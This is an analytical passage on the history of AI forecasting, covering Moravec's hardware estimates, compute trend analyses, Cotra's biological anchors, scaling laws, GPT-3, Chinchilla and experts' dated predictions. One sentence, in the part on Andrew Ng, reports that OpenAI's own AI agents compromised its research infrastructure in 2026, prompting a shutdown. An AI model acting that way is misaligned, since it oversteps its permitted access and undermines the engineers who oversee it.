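Many experienced AI researchers thought human-level machines were centuries away because fifty years of work had produced so little. Moravec replied that a lack of computing power had held the field back for thirty of those years. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because laboratories bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, and they began to recognise continuous speech and follow roads.

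Chess was the main exception, because computer companies lent the programmers their best machines. Chess programs improved throughout the period and eventually beat the world champion. This is good evidence that hardware had held other projects back, but chess was also unusual in having a known method, search, that turned extra speed into better play. Translation had no such method in 1970, so a faster computer would not have made the translations better.

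Moravec's best forecast in the 1998 paper was that learning would become increasingly important. He noticed that programs for reading print relied on hand-built detectors when computers ran at 10 MIPS, and that programs that learned from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. He expected large computers "at the factory" to process training data under human supervision, and the results to be copied into many smaller machines. Builders now train and distribute neural networks in much this way.

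### How his hardware and robot dates turned out

The hardware forecasts of 1988 and 1998 did well. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, and the cluster ran at over 10 trillion operations a second. That met Moravec's 1988 target for a supercomputer six years early. The forecast for home computers has nearly come true as well. A graphics card that Nvidia released in 2022 for about $1,600 can do roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, although it is less flexible than the general-purpose machine he had in mind.

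The Virginia Tech cluster had as much computing power as Moravec had once thought a human brain needed, and nobody could make it intelligent. He had not claimed that the hardware alone would be enough, and he expected the robots themselves to come later. In an article for Scientific American, he predicted that by 2010 robots as big as people would dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage, with mental abilities similar in many respects to a lizard's. That forecast failed, since the household robots on sale in 2010 were mostly small vacuum cleaners. He also predicted a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040, and that forecast is still open.

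### Waltz and the shortage of forecasts

The collection that Muehlhauser studied contains three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men made their forecasts by extrapolating computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's.

In *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, Waltz (1988) relied on the falling cost of parallel computers. Doubling the power of a single-processor computer usually more than doubled its cost, but adding processors could double the power of a parallel machine. He worked with the Connection Machine, which had up to 65,536 processors and cost about a twentieth as much as a conventional supercomputer with the same performance. The price of memory had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years, or ten-millionfold altogether. He expected mass-produced processors to get cheaper just as fast.

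Unlike Moravec in 1976, Waltz also thought the field was using the wrong methods. Like Dreyfus, he doubted that anyone could list every relevant fact in advance. Even a rule that birds fly needs exceptions for penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet in cement. He preferred systems that learned from examples, including neural networks, and parallel hardware made these practical. Waltz was right about the chips and about learning, although he expected the best near-term applications to combine learned systems with traditional AI programs.

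Three forecasts are too few to show what the field believed, and the collection is incomplete. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth summer project, published *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He forecast that the hardware for a machine with human-level ability in specific fields would cost about $100,000 by 2005, and that the machine would arrive between 2001 and 2055. He allowed up to fifty years for one theoretical step, a general theory of problem solving, so most of the width of his range came from the missing theory (McCarthy's problem) rather than the hardware (Moravec's).

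### Shane Legg's forecast for 2028

Shane Legg based his forecast on the growth of computing power and a claim about learning. In December 2009, the year before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, he wrote on his blog that he expected human-level AI in 2028, with a 90 per cent range from 2018 to 2036. When Alexander Kruel interviewed him in 2011, he gave a 10 per cent chance by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. He had become less sure that it would arrive by 2036, which he had thought very likely in 2009.

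In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still put the chance at about 50 per cent by 2028. He traced the idea to about 2001, when he had read Kurzweil and become convinced that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would make algorithms that could use both more and more valuable, so people would work harder to find them. He expected that by the 2020s builders would be able to train a system on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

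This reasoning has held up so far. Computing power and data grew, and builders found methods that could exploit them. The forecast itself is open until the end of 2028, and it will be hard to score even then, because people may disagree about whether a given system meets Legg's definition, a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive task people typically do. If no such machine exists by then, that won't refute him, because he gave that outcome even odds.

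### OpenAI's estimate of training compute

Moravec and Waltz measured how much computing a given amount of money would buy. In *AI and Compute*, a May 2018 post, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI instead measured how much computing builders used to train their largest systems. They estimated that this amount had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 (corrected from 3.5 months). It grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program of 2017. At the two-year doubling of Moore's law, it would have grown about sevenfold.

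Amodei and Hernandez concluded that more compute had been a key part of recent progress, and that people should prepare for systems far beyond the current ones in case the trend continued. Others argued that if progress depended on this growth in compute, it should be expected to slow, because builders had achieved most of the growth by spending more, and spending cannot rise that fast for long. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5-fold a year. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing every year, spending has to rise about eightfold a year, and a $10 million training run in 2018 becomes one of over $300 billion in 2023.

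The trend did not continue at that rate. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, took only about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero. Had the trend held, compute would have grown more than 500-fold in the 31 months between them. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues used a larger set of systems and found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. The research organisation Epoch AI later estimated similar growth, of four to five times a year.

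Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 200,000, while doubling every six months multiplies it by about 1,000. Amodei and Hernandez were right that training compute was growing much faster than Moore's law and that this mattered, but they had fitted their line to a few years of data that ended with an exceptionally large training run. The slower growth in compute did not slow progress as some readers had expected, because builders kept finding ways to get more from each operation.

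### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy rather than an AI builder, turned this kind of reasoning into a formal model. She estimated the compute needed to train a mind, whereas Moravec had estimated the power needed to run one. By Moravec's 1998 figure, a brain does about $10^{23}$ operations in thirty years. Training GPT-3 took about as many, yet it was nowhere near human-level, so either his figure for the brain was too low or GPT-3 learned much less efficiently than a person.

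Since nobody knew how much training compute human-level AI would take, Cotra used several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. Some started from the computing capacity of the human brain and varied how far ahead the system would have to plan. One added up the computing done by the brains of all animals throughout evolution. She gave each guess a weight and combined them. She then estimated how fast "effective compute" would grow, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If training needs $R$ operations, builders can now afford $C$, and effective compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, the wait in years is

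$$t = \frac{\log(R/C)}{\log g}$$

Her central date fell in the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared the model in 2026 with what had happened since. It took its figures from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had used Epoch's data. Cotra had come close on how much companies would spend and on how fast computing would get cheaper, though she left out the growing length of training runs. Her large error was in algorithmic progress. She had assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 200 per cent, which means a threefold improvement. Over five years this compounds to

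$$\frac{3.0^5}{1.3^5} \approx \frac{243}{3.7} \approx 65$$

so by 2025 each operation was worth about 65 times as much as the model implied. With the smaller errors included, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. That is about 140,000-fold in five years against an expected 600-fold, and the model would have needed more than nine years to get as far.

Cotra's figure came mainly from work by Hernandez and Tom Brown, who had retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019. The compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70 per cent a year. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because researchers could not work on it directly as they could on a narrow task with a clear test. The argument was reasonable, but it moved her estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that algorithms improve much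 faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already made the obvious improvements. Cotra had said that she had done very little research on this part of the model and spent the least time on it.

No outcome has yet refuted the forecast for the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten treats it as a failure because few people now find it plausible, which is premature. When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into a related model by Tom Davidson, the model gave 2030, and the review notes that this matches the current mood. Current opinion is weak evidence for or against either date, because the people who hold it have seen the same growth. However, an important input to the forecast was wrong, and correcting it brings the date forward by many years.

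The anchors attracted the most criticism at the time but turned out to matter least. The model covered a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude, so a tenfold error in the requirement would add less than two years at the growth Cotra assumed. Removing all the anchors except the most plausible one barely changes the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. No method had done so by 2026, though he was right to expect human-level AI sooner than the model predicted. The blogger nostalgebraist thought the result depended mainly on Moore's law continuing. He was wrong about which number mattered most, but he pointed out how little evidence supported the number for algorithms.

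Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, made the most useful criticism. He pointed out that Cotra had entered the rate of algorithmic progress as a single value instead of a range, so her forecast did not reflect her uncertainty about it. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favour. A range from 30 to 200 per cent a year would have given those dates a much higher probability and shown readers how much the forecast depended on the number she had studied least.

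## The bet on scaling language models

Ajeya Cotra's model estimated how much training compute human-level AI might need, but did not specify what people would train with it. A few researchers at OpenAI planned to take a neural network that predicts text and make it much larger while barely changing its design. The main test of this idea was GPT-3, in May 2020.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on GPT-3, gwern sets out a strong version of the idea. Once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way for a network to reduce its errors. The hypothesis is mainly a claim about method and gives no date, though its supporters expected the method to produce human-level AI eventually.

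### What the researchers had said before GPT-3

Ilya Sutskever was confident in large neural networks by December 2014, two years after he helped build AlexNet. In a conference talk on a program that translated English into French, he said that anyone who trained a very big network on a big dataset was guaranteed to succeed. He argued that biological neurons are so slow that whatever a person does in a tenth of a second can involve only about ten sequential steps, so a network with ten layers should be able to do it too.

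That argument covers recognising a face or a word, but not writing an essay. The translation program also learned from matched pairs of sentences rather than raw text. So the talk is good evidence that Sutskever believed in larger models and more data, but weak evidence that he expected anything like GPT-3.

Sutskever came closer to this bet in April 2017, when he, Alec Radford and Rafal Jozefowicz trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was favourable, although they had not trained it to do so. By the summer of 2019, according to gwern, Sutskever was saying, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." The remark is second-hand, and it can't be scored as a forecast because he didn't say how much compute was needed or what the amazing things would be.

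In interviews, Dario Amodei has described an internal memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he dates to 2017. He says he argued in it that clever techniques mattered much less than a few basic ingredients, including raw compute, plenty of varied data, and a training goal that remains useful as the system grows. If the memo reads as he remembers it, it was an excellent forecast. But he described it after the idea had succeeded, so hindsight may have improved his account.

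His published record contains less but is more reliable. In the May 2018 post on training compute, he and Danny Hernandez wrote that more compute had been a key part of recent progress. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3 was published, he and nine others wrote in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that they expected larger language models to perform better than current ones and to learn more from each example.

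People outside OpenAI had similar ideas. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported that error fell as a power of the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Baidu had a curve to extrapolate more than two years before GPT-3, but it did not build a comparable model first. In March 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published an essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge, citing chess, Go, speech and vision. The success of text prediction fits his argument, but he recommended search and learning in general and did not forecast it.

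### Why predicting text might produce general ability

At each step of pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error, called the loss, depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Over $n$ tokens, with $p_i$ for the probability of the $i$-th correct token, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

The unit is the nat. The right token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred.

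It isn't obvious that this should produce anything more than a good imitation of style. The case for expecting more depends on the order in which a model can reduce its loss. In the account that gwern gives, the easy improvements come early and are large, and the later ones are small and increasingly hard. He measures the loss per character in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats), and his figures are only illustrative:

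| What the model has learned | Loss in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is, and where spaces fall | About 5 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | Under 3 |
| Enough about word order for sentences to start making sense | About 2 |
| Enough to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| As much as a human reader | About 0.7 |

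Late in training, a mistake that any reader would notice hardly affects the loss. One of gwern's examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that doesn't connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Keeping track of which characters in a story are dead, or knowing that ice cream in a freezer does not melt, lowers the average loss even less, because few sentences depend on it. But once a model has learned spelling and grammar, only things like these are left to learn, so any further reduction in the loss has to come from them. Similarly, a text predictor gets a very small reward for handling Bar-Hillel's box in the pen as if it knew the sizes of toy boxes and playpens.

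The argument shows that a perfect predictor of human text would need something like understanding, but not that anyone could train a model to get close to perfect prediction, a gap that gwern admits had kept him from believing it. There might be too little text in the world to teach the rare and difficult cases. A model might use its capacity to memorise more facts without learning to reason. The networks of the time might have had a defect that no amount of data could fix. Other methods also produce intelligence in theory but need a computer larger than the universe. Nobody could settle this by argument, so it mattered how fast the loss fell as models grew.

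### The scaling law of 2020

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports experiments with transformers, a network design from 2017 that can draw directly on any earlier token when processing each new one. Kaplan and colleagues varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the training data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When parameters, data or compute was the limiting factor, loss fell along a smooth power law as that factor increased. Each doubling of the parameters reduced loss by about 5 per cent. The network's shape had little effect, even when the ratio of its width to its depth changed 40-fold.

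OpenAI fitted a similar curve when it trained GPT-3. With the loss $L$ in nats per token and the training compute $C$ in petaflop/s-days, it is

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that does $10^{15}$ operations a second, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations altogether. GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, which gives

$$2.57 \times 3640^{-0.048} \approx 1.73$$

For a thousand times as much compute, the formula gives

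$$2.57 \times 3{,}640{,}000^{-0.048} \approx 1.24$$

A loss of 1.73 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 18 per cent, and a loss of 1.24 means about 29 per cent. So a thousandfold increase in compute removes only 28 per cent of the loss, and the formula doesn't make clear whether anyone would notice the difference.

The figure of 1.24 is also less secure than the first. The formula has no floor, so with enough compute the loss would fall to almost nothing, which is impossible because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curves had to level off. Under their plan for spending compute, data grew so slowly that two of their equations eventually contradicted each other. This happened at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7, though they warned that these values could be wrong by a factor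 of ten in either direction. GPT-3's training compute was just short of that point, and a thousand times as much would be about 360 times the compute at that point.

The law passed a fair test within its range. The January 2020 paper's slightly different fit, $L = (3.1 \times 10^8 / C)^{0.050}$, gives 1.76 for GPT-3's compute, while the later curve gives 1.73. The comparison is loose because the two fits used different text and did not count compute in quite the same way. Still, Kaplan and colleagues published their formula before OpenAI announced GPT-3, and their largest model was over a hundred times smaller than GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and reported at most a slight departure from the trend over two further orders of magnitude of compute. Few forecasts by AI builders have been as precise or as accurate.

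The forecast covered only loss, not which abilities would appear. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvement in loss could hide qualitative changes in ability. They compared it to economic growth, where a steady total doesn't show which inventions produced it.

### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web. Until then, researchers had usually trained a language model further on thousands of labelled examples for each task. With GPT-3, they could put a few dozen worked examples before a new question and let the model continue the pattern, without changing its weights. Brown and colleagues call this few-shot learning. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had done poorly on tasks without further training, and answered only 4 per cent of the questions in one standard set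 correctly.

Arithmetic is the clearest example of a jump in ability that the loss curve did not show. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. That model got about half of its two-digit additions and subtractions right and fewer than a tenth of the harder problems. GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right, along with 80 per cent of the three-digit additions, 94 per cent of the three-digit subtractions and about a quarter of the four-digit sums.

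The larger model's advantage probably did not come from memorising more sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation rather than recalling an answer.

Part of the jump may come from the scoring, though, because an answer counted only if every digit was right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50 to 90 per cent, its accuracy on three-digit answers rises from about 12 to 73 per cent. An ability that improves fairly steadily can therefore look sudden on such a test. Knowing this would still not have helped anyone predict in 2019 how large a model had to be before it could add.

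GPT-3's results were uneven in other ways. About 80 people per model tried to tell short news articles written by the models from real ones. They were right 52 per cent of the time for GPT-3, barely better than guessing, and 86 per cent of the time for a deliberately bad model. GPT-3 scored 65 per cent on a set of analogy questions from an American college entrance test, on which applicants had averaged 57. Yet it could not spell words backwards, did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. A programming error had also let some test questions into the training data. Brown and colleagues found that this made little difference to most scores, and marked the doubtful scores.

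GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, countered a published doubt about scaling. Earlier in 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had noted that a doubling of model size had raised the best score on the test by only 1.5 points, and they argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 scored 76 per cent without worked examples, 8 points above the previous best, and 86 per cent with them.

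The first of these gains contradicts Bisk and colleagues less than it seems to. GPT-3 was about ten times the size of the previous record holder, or a little over three doublings, so their own rate would have produced about 5 points. They had measured the trend roughly correctly but were wrong to think it too slow to be worth following. They also didn't foresee how much better a larger model would use examples.

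In his essay, gwern asks whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that these abilities would appear where they did, and answers, "Not that I know of." This is compatible with the success of the scaling law, because he was asking about abilities. He says he was surprised too. He had taken several models from 2019 and 2020 as signs that the curves were starting to bend, and had expected further growth to be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters. In December 2020 he also reported that almost no researcher would go on record about what a trillion-parameter model would be able to do. The people who were right about scale had predicted that larger models would be better, and by how much on one measure, but not what the models would be better at.

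### Why better-funded laboratories did not build it

DeepMind and Google Brain, which both belonged to Google's parent company, had the money and technical knowledge to train GPT-3 first. GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million to train, by gwern's estimate, and needed only about twice the compute of DeepMind's own AlphaGo Zero. Google researchers had also invented the transformer, the architecture GPT-3 uses.

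Gwern thinks neither DeepMind nor Google Brain believed in the strong scaling hypothesis. He thinks DeepMind held a weak version, in which researchers would have to discover the right algorithms for memory, planning, exploration and so on, much as the brain has different parts, and could then scale up each one. This would explain why DeepMind took so much inspiration from neuroscience, and why it spent heavily on scaling up a system such as AlphaZero once the method had proved itself, but not on a plain text predictor. He thinks Google Brain was too interested in short-term practical uses, such as improving Google Translate.

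OpenAI had less money and fewer staff than DeepMind. If it had copied DeepMind's approach, it would probably have come second, so it gave up little by trying something else. It set up a for-profit company in 2019 so that investors could pay for the computing.

This is an outsider's reading of what the laboratories published and what their researchers wrote on social media, as gwern acknowledges. It fits the facts, but the laboratories may instead have been busy with better-established projects. A laboratory with several successful projects has to take computers away from one of them to try an expensive idea, whatever its leaders think of the idea. The published record doesn't show whether the laboratories doubted the idea or had other priorities.

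His essay criticised experts for underestimating scale, but he failed to foresee how quickly their employers would be persuaded of its importance. He thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophies because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. For five months he seemed to be right, since nobody released a comparable model larger than the 17-billion-parameter one that Microsoft had announced before GPT-3. Several larger models followed, and by early 2022 they included Jurassic-1 with 178 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion, and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion.

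### What language researchers believed in 2022

Academic researchers were slower to accept the bet on scaling. The best measure of their views is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey conducted in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and about six months before ChatGPT. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language.) Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

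One statement in the survey was that scaling up established techniques, with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in the field. About 17 per cent of respondents agreed, but on average respondents had guessed that about 47 per cent would. The second figure is approximate because they chose their guesses from bands 20 points wide, but this imprecision is far too small to explain the gap.

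This gap affects how people argue. Researchers who believe that half their field has gone over to scaling will write papers against it as if they were an outnumbered minority. Outsiders who read those papers will conclude that belief in scaling was widespread, which in 2022 it was not. When respondents chose the area that would produce the most influential advances of the next ten years, the largest group picked problem formulation and task design. Respondents had expected hardware and data to be the most popular answer.

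It would be unfair to count the other 83 per cent as wrong about language models. The statement was so extreme that even someone who expected scale to solve nine important problems out of ten had to disagree with it. It also covers the whole century, so it is still open. Narrow majorities of the same respondents said that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence, and that the subject should concern their field. Many evidently thought that scaling was working and that something else would be needed too.

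The sample was also not fully representative. Michael and colleagues restricted their results to the 327 respondents who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of those who qualified. Americans were over-represented, researchers in Asia were under-represented, and 73 per cent of respondents worked at universities. A survey of companies that were training large models would probably have found more people who believed in scaling. The survey is still a much better record of academic opinion than quotations from the most outspoken people on each side.

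### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model and only a little for more data, advice that did not hold up. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. This seems at odds with their own exponents, which show loss falling slightly faster with data than with parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they relied instead on the finding that a larger model reaches a lower loss from the same number of tokens. OpenAI followed the advice with GPT-3, which was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Other developers copied it, and most of the next large models used about the same number of tokens, regardless of their size.

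DeepMind found the mistake. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted the loss to both size and data:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of text itself. The next term is the penalty for limited model size, and the last is the penalty for limited training data. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so a builder with a fixed compute budget can reduce one penalty only by increasing the other. Enlarging the model while holding the data at 300 billion tokens does not change the last term.

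Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that builders should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. For ten times the compute, they recommended multiplying both by about 3.2, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann's team tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter model across a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5 per cent on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher, and it also needed less compute to run.

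| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |

The error came from Kaplan and colleagues using the same schedule for every training run. During training, builders gradually reduce the size of the steps by which they change the weights, and the loss is lowest if this reduction ends when the training data runs out. Losses measured partway through a run were therefore higher than they would have been in a run planned for that amount of data, which distorted the estimate of how much more data helps. Most of the models were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters, and the best allocation of compute changes somewhat with model size.

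In 2017, Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that data had to grow faster than model size. Kaplan and colleagues later found that it could grow more slowly, and mentioned the disagreement in their paper. The answer in 2022 was between the two. The disagreement was a reason in 2020 to test Kaplan's recipe before spending millions of dollars on it.

Later builders went well past Chinchilla's ratio, as the table shows. Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B on more than ten times the data the rule suggests, and *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found the same for almost all recent models with about 7 billion parameters. This change reflects a different goal rather than another correction of the same kind. Hoffmann and colleagues had minimised the cost of training, but a company also pays each time somebody uses the model, and a smaller model is cheaper to use. *Beyond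 Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process ten trillion tokens in use. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data would reduce the total compute by 28 per cent.

The correction undermined the recipe for scaling more than the bet on scaling itself. It showed that GPT-3 and its imitators had wasted a good deal of compute, and that maximising the number of parameters had been a mistake. But it also meant that builders could get a lower loss than they had expected from the same budget, and the claim that more compute gives better models survived. Data became much more important, so anyone forecasting progress also had to consider the supply of text.

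### Human feedback and reinforcement learning

In the limitations section of OpenAI's 2020 paper "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling pure text prediction was likely to "hit limits" and that some other approach would probably have to supplement it. Sutskever and Amodei were both among the paper's 31 authors. People sometimes attribute to OpenAI the opposite belief, that a large enough text predictor would be sufficient on its own.

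"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, gave three reasons why scaling up text prediction alone would probably hit limits. The training objective weights every token equally, even though some matter far more than others. A useful assistant has to act towards a goal, not just predict what comes next. A model trained only on text also lacks experience of the physical world. The paper suggested learning the objective from people, training further with reinforcement learning, and adding images.

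In early 2022 OpenAI reported on models that it had trained further on people's judgements of which answers were better. Evaluators preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. No plausible increase in scale alone would have achieved that improvement at so low a cost. The small model was much better at doing what the user wanted, though it was no more knowledgeable than GPT-3. GPT-3 might continue a question with more questions, because text on the web often does. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, and developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning even more.

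It is therefore hard to judge whether the strong scaling hypothesis was right about method. If it means that pretraining alone would be enough, later practice counts against it, and the GPT-3 paper had already given reasons to doubt it. If it means that simple, general training methods keep improving with compute, reinforcement learning is another example, and Sutskever and Amodei had both worked at a laboratory that was scaling up reinforcement learning for games before GPT-3. The broader reading fits the evidence better but is much harder to refute, since almost any successful method that uses more compute would confirm it. The OpenAI researchers deserve the most credit for their narrow predictions of January and May 2020, about how the loss would fall and why training models only to predict text would not be enough.

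## What deep learning's leading researchers predicted

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, which most of their colleagues had once given up on. Because they were right about neural networks, people take them seriously when they predict what will come next and when. Readers can judge whether they deserve that trust on timing by checking the dates they put on record. Hinton is the best case to examine because he has given several dates since 2015, and at least one has passed.

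### Human-level AI as it looked in 2015

Three years after AlexNet, Hinton gave the keynote talk at a Royal Society meeting in London. He told the philosopher Nick Bostrom there that AI would arrive "no sooner than 2070," according to *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom. He must have meant something like human-level AI, since he already had working neural networks. The date was a lower limit, so he was ruling out AI of that kind for the next 55 years.

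Other researchers in the profile were no bolder. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, called AI "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, said nobody responsible would predict anything "remotely like A.I." within five to ten years. By the time the ten years ended in late 2025, hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, which is arguably "remotely like A.I." even if it isn't AI in the sense Etzioni meant.

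Tomaso Poggio of MIT made a more specific forecast in October 2014. He said that describing the content of an image would be one of the hardest intellectual tasks for a machine and would need another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the network only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. He allowed that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong, and asked, "How do you decide?" His forecast was about describing images, not understanding them, which mostly settles the question against him. The first captioning programs made many mistakes, so one could argue that machines took a few more years to meet his standard, but not that they needed until 2034.

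Richard Sutton gave a 25 per cent chance of AI by 2030 and a 10 per cent chance that it would never come. Whether or not AI arrives by 2030, the result will not prove him wrong, but he did take the possibility of an early arrival seriously.

In March 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, told a conference that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. People might overcrowd Mars one day, he argued, but nobody had set foot there yet, so there was nothing useful to do about it.

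Ng's comparison has no date and is mostly advice about what to work on, so nobody can score it strictly, but the timing it implied has held up poorly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in July 2026 the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had compromised its research infrastructure. This was far from killer robots, but it was a practical problem for engineers eleven years after Ng spoke. Ng may still have been right that nobody could have done useful work on the problem in 2015.

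### Ford's interviews in 2018

For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI, including Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng. He asked each for the year by which there would be at least an even chance of human-level AI. Eighteen gave a year, and their answers averaged 2099. The other five declined to answer, though people sometimes quote the average as the view of all 23.

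Sixteen of the 18 also asked Ford not to publish their names beside their guesses, so readers can't tell from the survey what Hinton or Bengio thought. The two named respondents gave the earliest and latest dates: 2029 from Ray Kurzweil and 2200 from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. With so few answers, one person's can change the average considerably. Without Brooks's answer, it would be about 2093. All 18 dates were later than Shane Legg's 2028.

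In a larger survey from about the same time, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), machine learning researchers gave an even chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years, or by the early 2060s. That is an earlier date for a target at least as hard. Eighteen answers are too few to show whether the famous researchers were more cautious than their less famous colleagues or whether the difference comes from the wording and the averaging.

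The larger survey is more useful now because it also covered tasks with nearer dates. Researchers expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026 and driving trucks by 2027. ChatGPT was writing passable school essays at the end of 2022, and by 2024 the best models wrote better ones than most pupils, so the forecast for essays was at least a couple of years too late.

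### Hinton's advice about radiologists

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists immediately. As quoted by Data Skeptic, a machine learning podcast, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added, "it might be ten years". Many retellings leave out the ten-year estimate, which extends the deadline from 2021 to late 2026.

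Hinton reasoned that a network can train on far more scans than a radiologist sees in a career. The argument seemed compelling at the time because success at classifying images had set off the deep learning boom. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Bengio and Sutton were also on stage and that nobody objected. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* points out that Sutton nods in the video.

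Ng had reached a similar conclusion that year, telling *The Economist* that a highly trained radiologist might be more likely to lose work to a machine than the radiologist's own assistant, because the assistant did many different things.

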